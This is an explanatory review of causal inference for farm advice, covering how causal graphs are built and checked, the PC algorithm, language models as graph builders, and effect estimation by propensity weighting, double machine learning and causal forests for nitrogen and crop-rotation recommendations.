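Agronomists contribute much of their knowledge to a causal graph by leaving arrows out. Pearl's graph of the fumigated oat fields has no arrow from the eelworms present before treatment to the yield, because they affect the oats only through the eelworm numbers after treatment. It also has no arrow from the fumigant to the later growth of the surviving worms, because fumigants act only for a short time. That growth depends on birds and other predators, which appear as a hollow circle because nobody counted them. Another agronomist could dispute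 any of these choices.

Researchers leave some factors out of a graph because of what they know about the local farms. *Evaluating Digital Agriculture Recommendations with Causal Inference* (2022), for example, leaves out differences in farmers' skill because the farmers it studies belong to one cotton cooperative and follow much the same routines. Researchers also reuse published graphs, which saves work but carries over whatever the earlier authors left out. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Control Group Construction in Observational Causal Inference* (2025), which estimates the effect of fertiliser on crop growth, merges a fertiliser-and-yield graph from Pearl's textbook with a more detailed graph of soil processes.

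People drawing a causal graph can easily leave out an arrow by accident. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, a review of 234 health-research articles, found an average of 12 variables per graph. Twelve variables make 66 pairs, and the person drawing the graph has to decide whether to connect each pair. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reports a conjecture that people may do better when they work through a list, because it forces them to consider every possible connection.

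Experts also disagree. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, describe a graph of Alzheimer's disease that combines the work of five experts. Their individual graphs differed substantially, and the final version kept only arrows that at least two experts had drawn. In Nepal, *Constructing community fuzzy cognitive maps* compared farmers' and experts' maps of the causes and effects of conservation agriculture, a style of farming with little ploughing and permanent soil cover. The maps differed between farmers and experts and from village to village. *Differences in farmer and expert beliefs* found that the results of adopting these practices there matched the farmers' predictions better than the experts'. This finding is a good reason to ask farmers, though it doesn't show that they are better judges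 in general.

### Simulators and experiments

A crop simulator is a ready-made causal model. APSIM, a widely used simulator, calculates crop growth from equations for weather, soil water, nitrogen and plant development, and users can see from these equations which variables affect which others. *Understanding Corn Production Complexity* (2025), from Purdue University, reports that such simulators have uncertain parameters, need calibration, and make it difficult to give accurate advice for a particular site. Simulators also lack the arrows that represent confounding. In APSIM, the user enters the nitrogen rate, so the equations don't include a real farmer's reasons for applying more on poor soil.

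Experiments give the most direct evidence for an arrow. If researchers assign nitrogen rates at random, nothing about the field can influence them, and a difference in yield too large to be due to chance shows that nitrogen affects yield, directly or through something else. But *Causal Bandit Over Unknown Graphs* (2025) points out that each intervention on a farm is expensive and produces little data per season. It proposes an algorithm that uses existing records to help find the variable with the largest effect on yield, so fewer experiments are needed. Nobody is likely to run a trial for each of 66 pairs of variables, so most of a graph has to rest on other evidence.

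### Why records alone seldom settle the graph

Farm records are much cheaper than trials, and causal discovery means trying to work out a causal graph from them. The main obstacle is that different graphs can produce identical records. Srivastava and colleagues explain that with only two correlated variables, X and Y, we can't tell the direction of causation without further assumptions, because P(X) × P(Y|X) and P(Y) × P(X|Y) are the same distribution.

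A third variable doesn't always help. Suppose that weedy fields in some district have drier soil and lower yields. There are at least two possible reasons:

- Chain: weeds → soil moisture → yield. The weeds dry out the soil, and the crop suffers.
- Fork: weeds ← soil moisture → yield. Dry soil favours these weeds and also holds back the crop.

Weeding raises the yield under the chain but not under the fork, yet any set of records, however large, fits both graphs equally well. If W is weeds, M is moisture and Y is yield, the distribution of the records is P(W) × P(M|W) × P(Y|M) under the chain and P(M) × P(W|M) × P(Y|M) under the fork. The first two factors multiply to P(W, M) in both cases. Both graphs imply that weeds and yield are unrelated among fields with the same moisture.

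The PC algorithm of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines builds a graph by testing for such independencies. Suppose the correlations are −0.8 between weeds and moisture, 0.5 between moisture and yield, and −0.4 between weeds and yield. The algorithm then goes through four steps.

1. It joins every pair of variables with a plain line.
2. It tests each pair on its own. All three pairs are correlated, so all three lines stay.
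3. It tests each pair again among cases with the same value of the third variable. For weeds and yield the correlation is now (−0.4 − (−0.8 × 0.5)) / √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.5²)) = 0, so it deletes that line. The other two correlations shrink to −0.76 and 0.33, and their lines stay.
4. It looks for colliders. A collider is a variable that two others both affect. Moisture cannot be one, because comparing equally moist fields removed a correlation, and for a collider that comparison would create one.

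The result is weeds — moisture — yield, with no arrowheads. It stands for the chain, the fork and a chain running backwards from yield to weeds. The dates rule out the backward chain, since the harvest in August cannot affect moisture in June. To choose between the chain and the fork, someone has to weed randomly chosen plots or know whether these weeds dry out the soil. More accurate independence tests would not help. Mareis's *PC Algorithm for Causal Discovery* shows that the algorithm has limits even when every independence test gives the right answer.

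Colliders are the exception, because we can identify them from records. Sandy soil and heavy fertilising both increase leaching, which is the loss of nitrogen when water washes it below the roots. Suppose a trial assigns nitrogen rates regardless of soil, so that sandiness and nitrogen rate are uncorrelated, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with leaching. PC deletes the line between soil and nitrogen in step 2. If leaching were the middle of a chain or a fork, soil and nitrogen would be correlated, so leaching must be a collider, with both arrows pointing into it.

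Even this conclusion assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones and that no two influences cancel out. Farmers' decisions can break the second assumption. If the farmers in the two-soil wheat example had given the high nitrogen rate to 80 of the 100 poor fields and 20 of the 100 good ones, the heavily and lightly fertilised fields would both have averaged 7.4 t/ha. Nitrogen and yield would then be uncorrelated, and PC would delete the line between them in step 2, although nitrogen raises the yield on both soils.

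### How discovery algorithms do on farm data

The Purdue team ran a discovery algorithm on 82,080 maize seasons simulated in APSIM, a system whose workings are known. The algorithm, hill climbing, keeps adding, reversing or removing arrows as long as the graph's score improves. The only constraint the team set in advance was that yield could not be a cause. The learned graph had 47 arrows, most of which the team found sensible, but several contradicted the simulator's design. The graph had arrows from soil and from leaching to the nitrogen rate, although the team had set that rate, combining each of four levels with every other setting. It also had an arrow from leaching to the planting date.

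*Understanding Corn Production Complexity* suggests that sorting the values into five bins may have caused the algorithm's errors. Another possible explanation is that leaching is a collider. Soil and nitrogen rate both affect it, so they become correlated among seasons with equal leaching. If an algorithm wrongly draws the arrow from leaching to nitrogen rate, it needs another arrow from soil to nitrogen rate to account for that correlation.

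Experts had reviewed this graph. One of its arrows runs from the moisture level at which irrigation stops to the level at which it starts. The team writes that APSIM does not encode this relationship but that it "seems logical". People who see an arrow can often think of a reason for it, so an expert's approval of a finished graph is weaker evidence than a graph the same expert drew before seeing it.

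Real farm data are worse, and there is usually no known right answer to check the result against. *Learning Bayesian Networks with Heterogeneous Agronomic Data Sets* (2023), on maize trials, names small and heterogeneous datasets as the main difficulties. In *Hierarchical Causal Structure Learning*, Hermes, van Heerwaarden and colleagues (2025) deal with one kind of heterogeneity, which arises because plots in the same year share unrecorded conditions. They learn the arrows among plot-level variables from a single year, so that differences between years cannot distort them. They also assume that every effect among these variables is a smooth, non-linear curve plus normally distributed noise. Under that assumption, the wrong direction fits worse than the right one, so their method can direct lines that PC leaves undirected.

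In simulations built to satisfy these assumptions, the method did well when it had enough data. With eight measured variables, the number of arrows that had to be added, deleted or reversed to correct the learned model averaged 2.9 for 25 groups of 25 plots and 0.5 for 250 groups of 250 plots. With twenty variables, it fell from 8.8 to 2.3. Hermes and colleagues then applied the method to Swiss winter wheat, with an average of 459 plots a year. They had only four years of data, so they did not try to learn the arrows among variables that are the same for all plots in a year, such as the weather.

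The wheat graph has two direct causes of yield: the number of days until the ears emerge and the protein content of the grain. The second is debatable. High-protein wheat tends to yield less, but it's at least as plausible that plants that store more starch in the grain yield more and dilute their protein. In that case, protein content is a result of whatever determines the yield, and a farmer couldn't raise yields by lowering it.

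Knowing part of the order of the variables helps the search for a causal model, but only to a limited extent. *Estimation of Gaussian directed acyclic graphs using partial ordering information* (2019) sorted variables from dairy farms into ordered groups before the search. The algorithm recovered 14 of 31 arrows known from other information with five groups, and 17 with ten. A dairy scientist judged 19% and 17% of the estimated arrows, respectively, not to be meaningful.

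*Causal Modeling of Soil Processes* (2022) reports that models using discovered graphs reduced the squared error in estimates of soil carbon by 81% on average. Better prediction doesn't show that the arrows in a graph are right, since a chain and a fork can predict equally well. In a study of exchanges between plants, soil and air, Mäkelä, Melkas and colleagues showed that the discovered graph changes with the algorithm, its starting point and the prior knowledge it is given. They recommend treating the graph as a hypothesis for further study, which the farm results support.

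### Language models as graph builders

A language model can propose a graph's arrows from the names and descriptions of the variables, without any field records. *CausalSteward* (2026) instructs the model to work out what the variables mean, pick those that nothing else influences, work from causes to effects, and then revise its list of arrows. The instructions include "AN EDGE MORE IS BETTER THAN AN EDGE LESS", where an edge is an arrow. This fits Pearl's point that leaving an arrow out is the stronger assumption, provided the extra arrows point the right way. *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025) has a second language model check the first one's graph for inconsistencies and overlooked confounders, but the two may miss the same problems if they learned from much the same text.

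Language models' early successes at drawing causal graphs came partly from memory. Srivastava and colleagues gave models such as GPT-4 the name and variables of Asia, a small test graph that has circulated since the 1990s, and the models returned every arrow. The researchers then collected graphs published after the models' training data ended. Their accuracy measure, F1, combines the share of proposed arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found, and equals 1 for a perfect graph. One language-model method scored 0.93 on Asia but 0.54 on the new Alzheimer's graph. Using the language model's graph as a starting point for PC raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67, so both the field's literature and the records seem to help.

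In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Causal Discovery in Cerebral Palsy*, Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used two expert-drawn graphs of how children with cerebral palsy walk. In some runs, the language model could also use a library of more than 2,500 research articles.

| Method | F1, energy use in walking | F1, walking pattern |
|---|---|---|
| PC, from records | 0.18 | 0.24 |
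| Neural network, from records | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash with descriptions of the variables | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| The same model with article summaries and passages (RAPTOR) | 0.83 | 0.62 |

The language model clearly beat the methods that used only records, but the articles helped on one graph and hurt on the other. The score of 0.71 corresponds to finding 15 of the experts' 16 arrows and adding 11 that they had not drawn. Batool and colleagues kept the two papers with the experts' graphs out of the library, but the model may still have seen them in training. Neither study used the strongest models now available, so better scores may already be possible.

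Both of these tests are medical. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) comes closer to farming, with a text about rainfall, sunshine, arable land and rural income. It reports that language models struggle to build accurate graphs from realistic texts, whereas an economist picked out the three main causes in this text, though that comparison involves only one expert and one text. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues that language models should have no part in decisions about the graph. Under that restriction, a model can still help a farm adviser by listing candidate arrows for an agronomist to accept or reject.

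### What a wrong arrow does to an explanation

Mistakes in a graph matter because the graph determines which variables to adjust for. Leaf nitrogen in June, like leaf colour, is a mediator: it carries part of the fertiliser's effect to the yield. Suppose an extra 50 kg/ha of fertiliser nitrogen in spring raises leaf nitrogen by half a percentage point, each percentage point adds 1.2 t/ha of grain, and the fertiliser adds another 0.4 t/ha in other ways. The total effect is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.0 t/ha. An analyst who mistakenly draws the arrow from leaf nitrogen to fertiliser will treat leaf nitrogen as a confounder, compare only fields where it is equal, and estimate an effect of just 0.4 t/ha. If a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 10 kg of grain, the extra fertiliser costs the equivalent of 0.5 t/ha. The analyst would therefore reject the higher rate and explain, wrongly, that the extra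 fertiliser doesn't pay for itself, when the grain it adds is worth twice its cost.

The correct direction of the arrow depends on when the farmer measures the leaves. If the farmer measures them before deciding on a second dose, leaf nitrogen is a confounder for that dose, and the analyst should adjust for it.

Mediators also distort feature scores. In the Purdue simulations, a yield-forecasting model gave the crop's nitrogen uptake an importance of 0.39, compared with 0.15 for the fertiliser rate and 0.01 for the planting date. The team suspects that the score for uptake also reflects the importance of the management decisions that influence it.

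Adjusting for a collider creates an association that was not there. In the leaching example, soil and nitrogen rate have a correlation of 0 across all fields, but among fields with equal leaching their correlation is (0 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = −0.56. If a sandy field leaches no more than a clay field, something must be offsetting the effect of the sand, often a lower nitrogen rate. If sandy soil also yields less, the heavily fertilised fields in this comparison have better soil, and part of the soil's benefit will look like an effect of nitrogen. Assigning nitrogen rates at random does not protect a trial from this mistake.

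A mistake about the role of a third variable does not show up in the numbers in the records. *Causal inference*, an online textbook chapter, reproduces four artificial datasets by McGowan and colleagues in which the action and the outcome have the same linear relation, but the third variable plays a different role in each.

| Role of the third variable | Estimate without adjusting | Estimate after adjusting | True effect |
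|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Mediator | 1 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Collider | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Collider of two hidden causes ("M-bias") | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

In the last row, the third variable has two hidden causes, one of which also affects the action while the other also affects the outcome. Adjusting for the third variable biases the estimate of the action's effect, even though the action does not affect that variable.

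### Checking a graph

Records can show that a graph is wrong, though they seldom prove it right. The chain from weeds through moisture to yield implies that weeds and yield are unrelated among equally moist fields. If weedy fields still yield less than other fields with the same moisture, the graph is missing an arrow or a common cause, perhaps because the weeds also take up nutrients. The cerebral palsy researchers tested their experts' graphs against patient data in this way. The check cannot distinguish a chain from a fork. It also cannot reject a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables, because such a graph implies no independencies. In *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, the median graph had 46% of the possible arrows, which usually leaves some independencies to test.

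Comparing experts' graphs shows which arrows are doubtful. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) proposes asking many experts about individual pairs of variables and looking for the graph that best fits all their answers. This suits farming, where a soil scientist and an entomologist know different parts of the system. But pooling answers won't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

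To find missing variables, the modeller asks what else could affect both variables in each pair. Only 37% of the graphs in the health review included any unobserved variable, although the studies behind the others are unlikely to have measured everything relevant. Drawing a hidden variable lets the modeller check whether the effect can still be estimated without measuring it, as in the eelworm example.

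The analysis also has to follow the graph. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* examined 72 graphs and found that for 54% of them, the analysis adjusted for different variables than the graph required. Some researchers lacked data on a confounder they had drawn, and others adjusted for variables that were not confounders or were not in the graph. For 70% of the graphs, the researchers did not say what evidence supported the arrows.

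### Who chooses the variables

All these checks mostly take the choice of variables as given. Sitokonstantinou argued at the 2026 meeting of the European Geosciences Union (EGU) that available data and institutional priorities shape this choice. Research programmes and policies tend to focus on politically or economically important crops and regions, so smallholder farms and minor crops are underrepresented, and the actions that a model includes reflect that focus. Sitokonstantinou wants modellers to state these choices openly, but does not call them mistakes, since they reflect real constraints.

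In the fertiliser study with the merged graph, the data influenced the choice of variables, which suit what a satellite can detect better than they suit the farmer's decision. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Control Group Construction in Observational Causal Inference* defines the action as applying fertiliser at least once between September 2022 and May 2023, and measures the outcome by how green the fields looked in satellite images from May and June. The estimate can't help a farmer choose between 150 and 200 kg/ha, because both rates count as fertilised.

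Supporters of causal graphs can reply that a graph at least makes such choices visible. *Let's DAG in* makes this case for behavioural ecology. It cites a project in which 174 research teams analysed the same two datasets and got very different effects, some in opposite directions, largely because they included different variables in their models. With a graph, a reviewer can tell whether a disagreement is about statistics or about how the system works.

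The reply is convincing for the variables and arrows that people argue about. A crop forecaster with 30 inputs involves just as many choices, and nobody has to write down what they mean. But a graph can't show a crop for which nobody collected data, and readers can't judge arrows that come without reasons. So it matters who takes part before the variables are fixed. *Building causal models in pain research* describes a procedure that produces separate graphs from the literature, researchers and people with chronic pain, and then reconciles them. In a farm version, farmers would draw their own graph first, starting from the decisions they face.

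## Estimating the effect of a farm practice and turning it into advice

Once a causal graph shows which variables to adjust for, an analyst still has to calculate the effect. If the only such variable is soil type, and there are two types, back-door adjustment takes a few lines of arithmetic. Real records contain many more covariates, which are characteristics of each field such as soil, weather and location. Ten yes-or-no covariates make 1,024 groups. In a district of 200 fields, most of those groups would be empty, and few would contain both a heavily and a lightly fertilised field. Analysts therefore use models that combine data from similar fields.

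### Inverse propensity weighting

Inverse propensity weighting models the farmers' choices rather than the yields. The propensity score, e, is the probability that a field with given covariates gets the action. In the two-soil wheat data, the action is the high nitrogen rate, and e is 0.9 on poor soil and 0.1 on good soil. Each heavily fertilised field gets a weight of 1/e and each lightly fertilised field a weight of 1/(1 − e), so a field gets more weight if its farmer made the less common choice for that soil.

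| Soil | Nitrogen | Fields | Yield (t/ha) | Weight per field | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Low | 10 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Poor | High | 90 | 7 | 1.11 | 100 |
| Good | Low | 90 | 8 | 1.11 | 100 |
| Good | High | 10 | 9 | 10 | 100 |

The weighted mean is (100 × 7 + 100 × 9) / 200 = 8.0 t/ha for high nitrogen and (100 × 5 + 100 × 8) / 200 = 6.5 t/ha for low nitrogen. The effect is 1.5 t/ha, the same as with back-door adjustment.

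Large weights make the estimate sensitive to individual fields. If hail cuts the yield of one of the ten heavily fertilised fields on good soil by 5 t/ha, the plain average for high nitrogen falls by 0.05 t/ha, but the weighted average falls by 0.25 t/ha. With a propensity score of 0.01, one heavily fertilised field would represent a hundred fields.

### Double machine learning

Machine learning can predict yields and farmers' choices from dozens of covariates, but using its predictions directly to estimate effects is risky. *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* (Henningsen, Low and colleagues, 2025), a guide for agricultural economists, gives the example of Lasso, which keeps only the covariates that help most with prediction. Lasso may drop a confounder because another covariate carries nearly the same information, and dropping the confounder biases the estimated effect.

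*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016) set out a way around such problems. In its simplest form, double machine learning assumes that

Y = θN + g(X) + ε

where Y is the yield, N the nitrogen rate, X the covariates and ε the remaining variation. The function g can have any shape, and θ is the effect we want. The calculation has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict yield from the covariates alone, and subtract its prediction, l(X), from each field's yield.
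2. Train another model to predict the nitrogen rate from the covariates, and subtract its prediction, m(X), from each field's rate.
3. Regress the leftover yield on the leftover nitrogen.

The last step gives

θ = Σ (N − m(X)) × (Y − l(X)) / Σ (N − m(X))², summed over the fields.

N is 1 for the high nitrogen rate and 0 for the low rate. On poor soil, yield averages 6.8 t/ha and N averages 0.9. A heavily fertilised field there differs from these averages by 0.2 in yield and 0.1 in N, and a lightly fertilised one by −1.8 and −0.9. On good soil, the averages are 8.1 t/ha and 0.1, so the differences are 0.9 for both yield and N in a heavily fertilised field and −0.1 for both in a lightly fertilised one. Over all 200 fields, the products of the yield and N differences sum to 27 and the squares of the N differences sum to 18, so θ is 27/18 = 1.5 t/ha.

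Subtracting predictions only from the yields would have underestimated the effect of nitrogen. The difference in average leftover yield between heavily and lightly fertilised fields is only 0.54 t/ha, because the predicted yield for poor soil already includes the benefit of the nitrogen that most fields with poor soil received.

Using both predictions also protects the estimate from small errors in either. Suppose the yield model's predictions are too close together, at 7.1 and 7.8 t/ha instead of 6.8 and 8.1. The estimate is still 1.5 if the nitrogen model is right. If the nitrogen model's predictions are also too close together, at 0.8 and 0.2, the estimate drops to 1.05. So the method tolerates some error but needs two reasonably good models.

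The method also uses cross-fitting. A flexible model can fit its training fields so closely that almost no unexplained yield is left to analyse. To prevent this, the analyst splits the fields into, say, five parts and makes predictions for each part using models trained on the other four.

Even with these precautions, the result can depend on the machine-learning method used for the predictions. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, reanalysed a study of how pay affects the time it takes to fill jobs on an online labour platform. Their estimates varied enough between methods to change the economic conclusion, and it was hard to know in advance which method to choose.

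A single θ can also be a misleading average. The formula weights each kind of field by e(1 − e), which happens to be 0.09 on both soils. If the farmers had put the high rate on half of the good fields, the weight for good soil would have been 0.25. The estimate would then have been (0.09 × 2 + 0.25 × 1) / 0.34 = 1.26 t/ha, although the average effect over the district would still be 1.5 t/ha.

More flexible versions let the effect vary between fields. *A Causal Machine Learning approach for estimating the heterogeneous effects of fertilizer* (Quintero, Sitokonstantinou and colleagues, 2026) applies double machine learning to a survey of smallholder maize farmers in Tanzania. Farmers gained an estimated average of 18 kg of grain per kilogram of nitrogen and 60 kg per kilogram of phosphorus, in line with regional trials. Nitrogen tended to be more effective when farmers split it into several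 applications. The averages are easier to believe than the finding about splitting, because farmers who make several trips to fertilise a field may also weed it more carefully.

### Causal forests

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree splits fields into small groups, called leaves, by criteria such as whether rainfall exceeded 600 mm. Ordinary trees use splits chosen to group fields with similar yields, while Stefan Wager and Susan Athey's causal forest uses splits chosen to separate fields where the practice has different effects. In the wheat data, splitting by soil separates fields where nitrogen adds 2 t/ha from fields where it adds 1 t/ha. Splitting by altitude might separate high yields from low ones very well and still be useless to a causal forest, if nitrogen adds the same amount at every altitude.

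For a field with covariates x, tree number k estimates the effect as

τₖ(x) = (mean yield with the action in x's leaf) − (mean yield without it in x's leaf)

and the forest's estimate τ(x) is the average over all its trees. The trees are "honest", which means that one half of the sampled fields determines the questions and the other half supplies the yields for the formula. Without this split, a tree that tried hundreds of questions would find some group in which the heavily fertilised fields had been lucky, and would count their luck as an effect. Common software also subtracts predicted yields and propensity scores before growing the trees, much as double machine learning does.

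Kakimoto, Mieno and colleagues (2022), in *Causal forest approach for site-specific input management via on-farm precision experimentation*, applied the method to fertiliser rates. They simulated field experiments under various production scenarios and compared a causal forest with three kinds of yield-prediction model. The causal forest came closest to each site's most profitable nitrogen rate in every scenario. Predicting yields accurately did not guarantee that a model would find that rate.

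Results from real trials are less favourable. Kouame, Heuvelink and Bindraban (2026), in *Modeling and explaining fertilizer effect heterogeneity on maize yield in Ghana*, fitted a causal forest of 5,000 trees to 2,854 yields from randomised fertiliser trials. It estimated an average gain of 1.9 t/ha on fertilised plots, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 2.1. But it explained only 24% of the variation in the measured gains, while two ordinary forests explained 32% and 38%. Kouame and colleagues note the conflict with the simulations. The measures of accuracy differed, since a simulation has a known best rate, whereas differences between real plots are noisy. In both studies experiments set the rates, so neither tests the methods on records of farmers' own choices, where causal methods should help most.

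### What all three methods assume

The recorded covariates must account for all the confounding. If nobody had recorded soil in the wheat district, each of these methods would return −0.5 t/ha. The propensity score would be 0.5 for every field, so all weights would be equal and the weighted means would be the raw averages of 7.2 and 7.7. Double machine learning would predict a yield of 7.45 t/ha and a nitrogen value of 0.5 for every field, and regressing the yield residuals on the nitrogen residuals would give a slope of −0.5. A causal forest could not split the fields by soil. Henningsen and colleagues stress that causal machine learning replaces parts of established methods but keeps their assumptions, so it requires the same argument about confounders as an ordinary regression.

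The estimate also requires overlap, which means that every kind of field has some chance of getting the action and some chance of not getting it. If all poor fields had received the high rate, their propensity score would be 1, and the weight for a lightly fertilised poor field would be 1/0. A flexible model may still produce an estimate by extrapolating from fields with good soil.

The last condition is that what one farmer does must not affect the neighbours' results. Suppose two neighbouring fields have the same number of bollworms, and spraying one drives out ten, five of which move to the unsprayed field. The fields then differ by fifteen, although the sprayed field lost only ten, so comparing them overstates the effect of spraying. Kouame and colleagues say their data meet all three conditions because they come from randomised trials. Randomisation deals with confounding and overlap,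 but it doesn't stop rain from washing fertiliser from one plot into the next.

### From an effect to a recommendation

To turn an estimated effect into advice, we compare it with the cost of the action. Suppose the extra nitrogen in the wheat district costs the equivalent of 1.2 t/ha of grain. It adds 2.0 t/ha on poor soil, for a profit of 0.8 t/ha, but only 1.0 t/ha on good soil, for a loss of 0.2 t/ha. We therefore recommend the high rate wherever the conditional effect τ(x) exceeds 1.2 t/ha, which here means only on poor soil. The average effect of 1.5 t/ha also exceeds the cost, so someone who knew only the average would recommend the high rate everywhere.

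| Who gets the high rate | Average profit compared with the low rate everywhere (t/ha) |
|---|---|
| All fields | 0.30 |
| The fields that get it now (90 poor, 10 good) | 0.35 |
| Poor fields only | 0.40 |

Here, advice based on a correct average effect would leave the district worse off than no advice, because the farmers already take account of their soil and a blanket recommendation would override what they know. Advice is useful only if it improves on what farmers do now.

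An error in the estimated effect matters only if it makes the practice seem worth its cost when it isn't, or the reverse. If an analyst estimates the effect on poor soil at 1.6 t/ha when it is 2.0, the advice is still right. But if the analyst estimates the effect on good soil at 1.3 t/ha when it is 1.0, the advice is wrong, and a farmer who follows it loses a net 0.2 t/ha.

### How much nitrogen

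Farmers can choose any rate, not just a high or a low one, so they need a response curve, which gives the yield at each rate. *Non-Linear Model-Based Sequential Decision-Making in Agriculture* (2025) lists several common shapes, including the Mitscherlich curve:

f(x) = d + A(1 − e^(−kx))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the propensity score, and x is the nitrogen rate. The yield without nitrogen is d, the most that nitrogen can add is A, and k sets how quickly the curve flattens. The economic optimum is again the rate at which the slope equals b/1000, where b is the price ratio of nitrogen to grain:

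A × k × e^(−kx) = b/1000, so x = (1/k) × ln(1000 × A × k / b)

With A = 4 t/ha, k = 0.015 and b = 10, the best rate is ln(6) / 0.015 = 119 kg/ha. On a soil where nitrogen can add only 2 t/ha, it is 73 kg/ha. If the price ratio halves to 5, the best rate for the more responsive soil rises to 166 kg/ha.

At 119 kg/ha, each kilogram of nitrogen has returned 28 kg of grain on average, but the last kilogram adds only 10 kg. A farmer therefore can't use an average, such as the 18 kg found in Tanzania, to decide how much nitrogen to apply. That decision requires the whole curve of yield against nitrogen rate, which Quintero and colleagues also estimated. In Ghana, Kouame and colleagues had trials with many different rates, but they put every plot with at least 45 kg/ha of nitrogen, and enough phosphorus and potassium, into a single "fertilised" group. They acknowledge that this limits what they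 can learn from their model about the best rate.

The curve must show the expected yield if someone set the nitrogen rate to x, E[Y | do(N = x)]. Where farmers apply more nitrogen to poorer soil, a curve fitted directly to their records is too flat, and the recommended rate is too low.

Profit changes little near the optimum. In the example with a best rate of 119 kg/ha, applying 20 kg/ha less reduces profit by the equivalent of only 0.03 t/ha of grain. A farmer can therefore save a good deal of nitrogen with little loss of profit. Because the differences in profit are so small, finding the exact optimum also takes a lot of data.

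### Choosing among 16 fertiliser programmes

Arya, Soale and Moradi Rekabdarkolaee (2026) use this flatness in *Near-Optimal Nitrogen Recommendations for Precision Agriculture via Sequential Screening and Hierarchical Refinement*. Their data come from 49 maize trials in eight Midwestern US states between 2014 and 2016. Each trial divided a field into blocks, usually four, and randomly assigned nitrogen programmes within each block. The 16 programmes combine a dose at planting with a dose beside the growing rows.

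The procedure first screens the programmes within each state. Programme a stays in the running if

UCB(a) ≥ (highest LCB of any remaining programme) − ε

where UCB and LCB are the upper and lower ends of the confidence interval for a programme's mean yield and ε is a tolerance in bushels per acre. The procedure thus drops a programme only when there is good evidence that it yields clearly less than another. At each site, it then takes the surviving programmes whose average yield there is close to the best and recommends the one with the least nitrogen.

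Arya and colleagues first judged the recommendations on the same data that had produced them. They then repeated the analysis with one block of each trial held out for testing.

| Recommendation | Yield, same data (bushels/acre) | Nitrogen, same data (lb/acre) | Yield, held-out blocks | Nitrogen, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-yielding programme overall | 212.7 | 240 | 211.8 | 250 |
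| Highest-yielding programme in each state | 214.8 | 247 | 211.6 | 237 |
| State screening, then least nitrogen | 178.9 | 70 | 178.7 | 72 |
| Screening on a regression model's predictions | 207.2 | 185 | 206.0 | 180 |
| State screening, then refinement by site | 217.4 | 180 | 211.8 | 192 |

On held-out blocks, the yield advantage disappears but most of the nitrogen saving remains. The site-refined recommendations match the yield of the state recommendations with 45 lb/acre (about 51 kg/ha) less nitrogen. The held-out blocks lie in the same fields and seasons as the others, so this result doesn't show how well the advice would work on a new farm or in a new year.

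Screening by state and then choosing the remaining programme with the least nitrogen did very badly. Arya and colleagues suggest that it eliminated too many programmes too early, but the screening rule makes it more likely that it eliminated too few. With little data the confidence intervals are wide, so poor low-nitrogen programmes pass the screening. The procedure then picks the one with the least nitrogen, as if every programme not shown to be worse were just as good.

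In another case of accurate yield predictions and mediocre advice, the regression model fitted yields better than the other models the researchers compared, but its recommendations led to lower yields than those based on simple averages.

The procedure leaves out prices. When Arya and colleagues tried different tolerances on the held-out blocks, raising the tolerance ε to about 10 bushels per acre saved a lot of nitrogen for a fairly small loss of yield, and beyond that yields fell faster. A farmer who gives up 10 bushels of maize (560 lb) to save 40 lb of nitrogen comes out ahead only if a pound of nitrogen costs more than 14 lb of maize.

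### Crop rotation in four countries

Trials like these are expensive, and too few exist to show how every practice performs in every climate. In *Precrop Payoffs*, Kluger, Di Tommaso and Lobell (2025) instead used satellite data to study how the previous year's crop affects this year's yield. They sampled points from crop maps of the United States, Canada, France and north-eastern China. For each pair of crops, they compared places that had switched crops with places that had grown the same crop two years in a row. They measured how green the crop became at its peak and used American county statistics to help convert this to yield. A causal forest of 200 trees adjusted for location, year and weather, and for irrigation in the United States.

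Many places had propensity scores near 0 or 1, because some regions almost always rotate a given crop and others almost never do. Kluger and colleagues therefore reported an overlap-weighted average:

Σ τ(x) × e(x) × (1 − e(x)) / Σ e(x) × (1 − e(x)), summed over the sampled points.

This gives most weight to places where both practices are common. It makes the estimate more stable, but the estimate is least informative about places where hardly anyone rotates and advice to rotate would be new.

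Rotation generally raised yields, most for spring wheat and least for maize. Over 36 combinations of country and crops, the average gain from a two-crop rotation was about 3.7 times the further gain from adding a third crop. The benefits tended to be larger in rainier conditions, and the benefits of legumes such as soybeans were smaller in warmer conditions. The preceding crops that farmers most often choose were usually among the best, so, as in the wheat example, changing those choices may raise yields less than a comparison with no rotation suggests.

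Some of the estimates would be misleading if used as advice. Maize and soybeans grown after pasture in Canada appeared to do worse than the same crops grown twice in a row. But about 64% of these points had switched out of pasture only once in ten years, so many were probably newly ploughed land of lower quality. The estimate therefore probably reflects which land people chose to plough, and is a poor reason for a farmer to leave pasture out of a rotation.

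American farmers also receive advice to use less fertiliser on maize after soybeans. Kluger and colleagues did not measure fertiliser use, which they say can be viewed as a mediator rather than a confounder. Their estimate is therefore the combined effect of rotating crops and cutting fertiliser as farmers usually do. The gain in maize yield would probably be larger for a farmer who kept the fertiliser rate the same. The estimates cover only the second crop, so a farmer deciding whether to plant soybeans this year also has to consider what the soybeans will earn.

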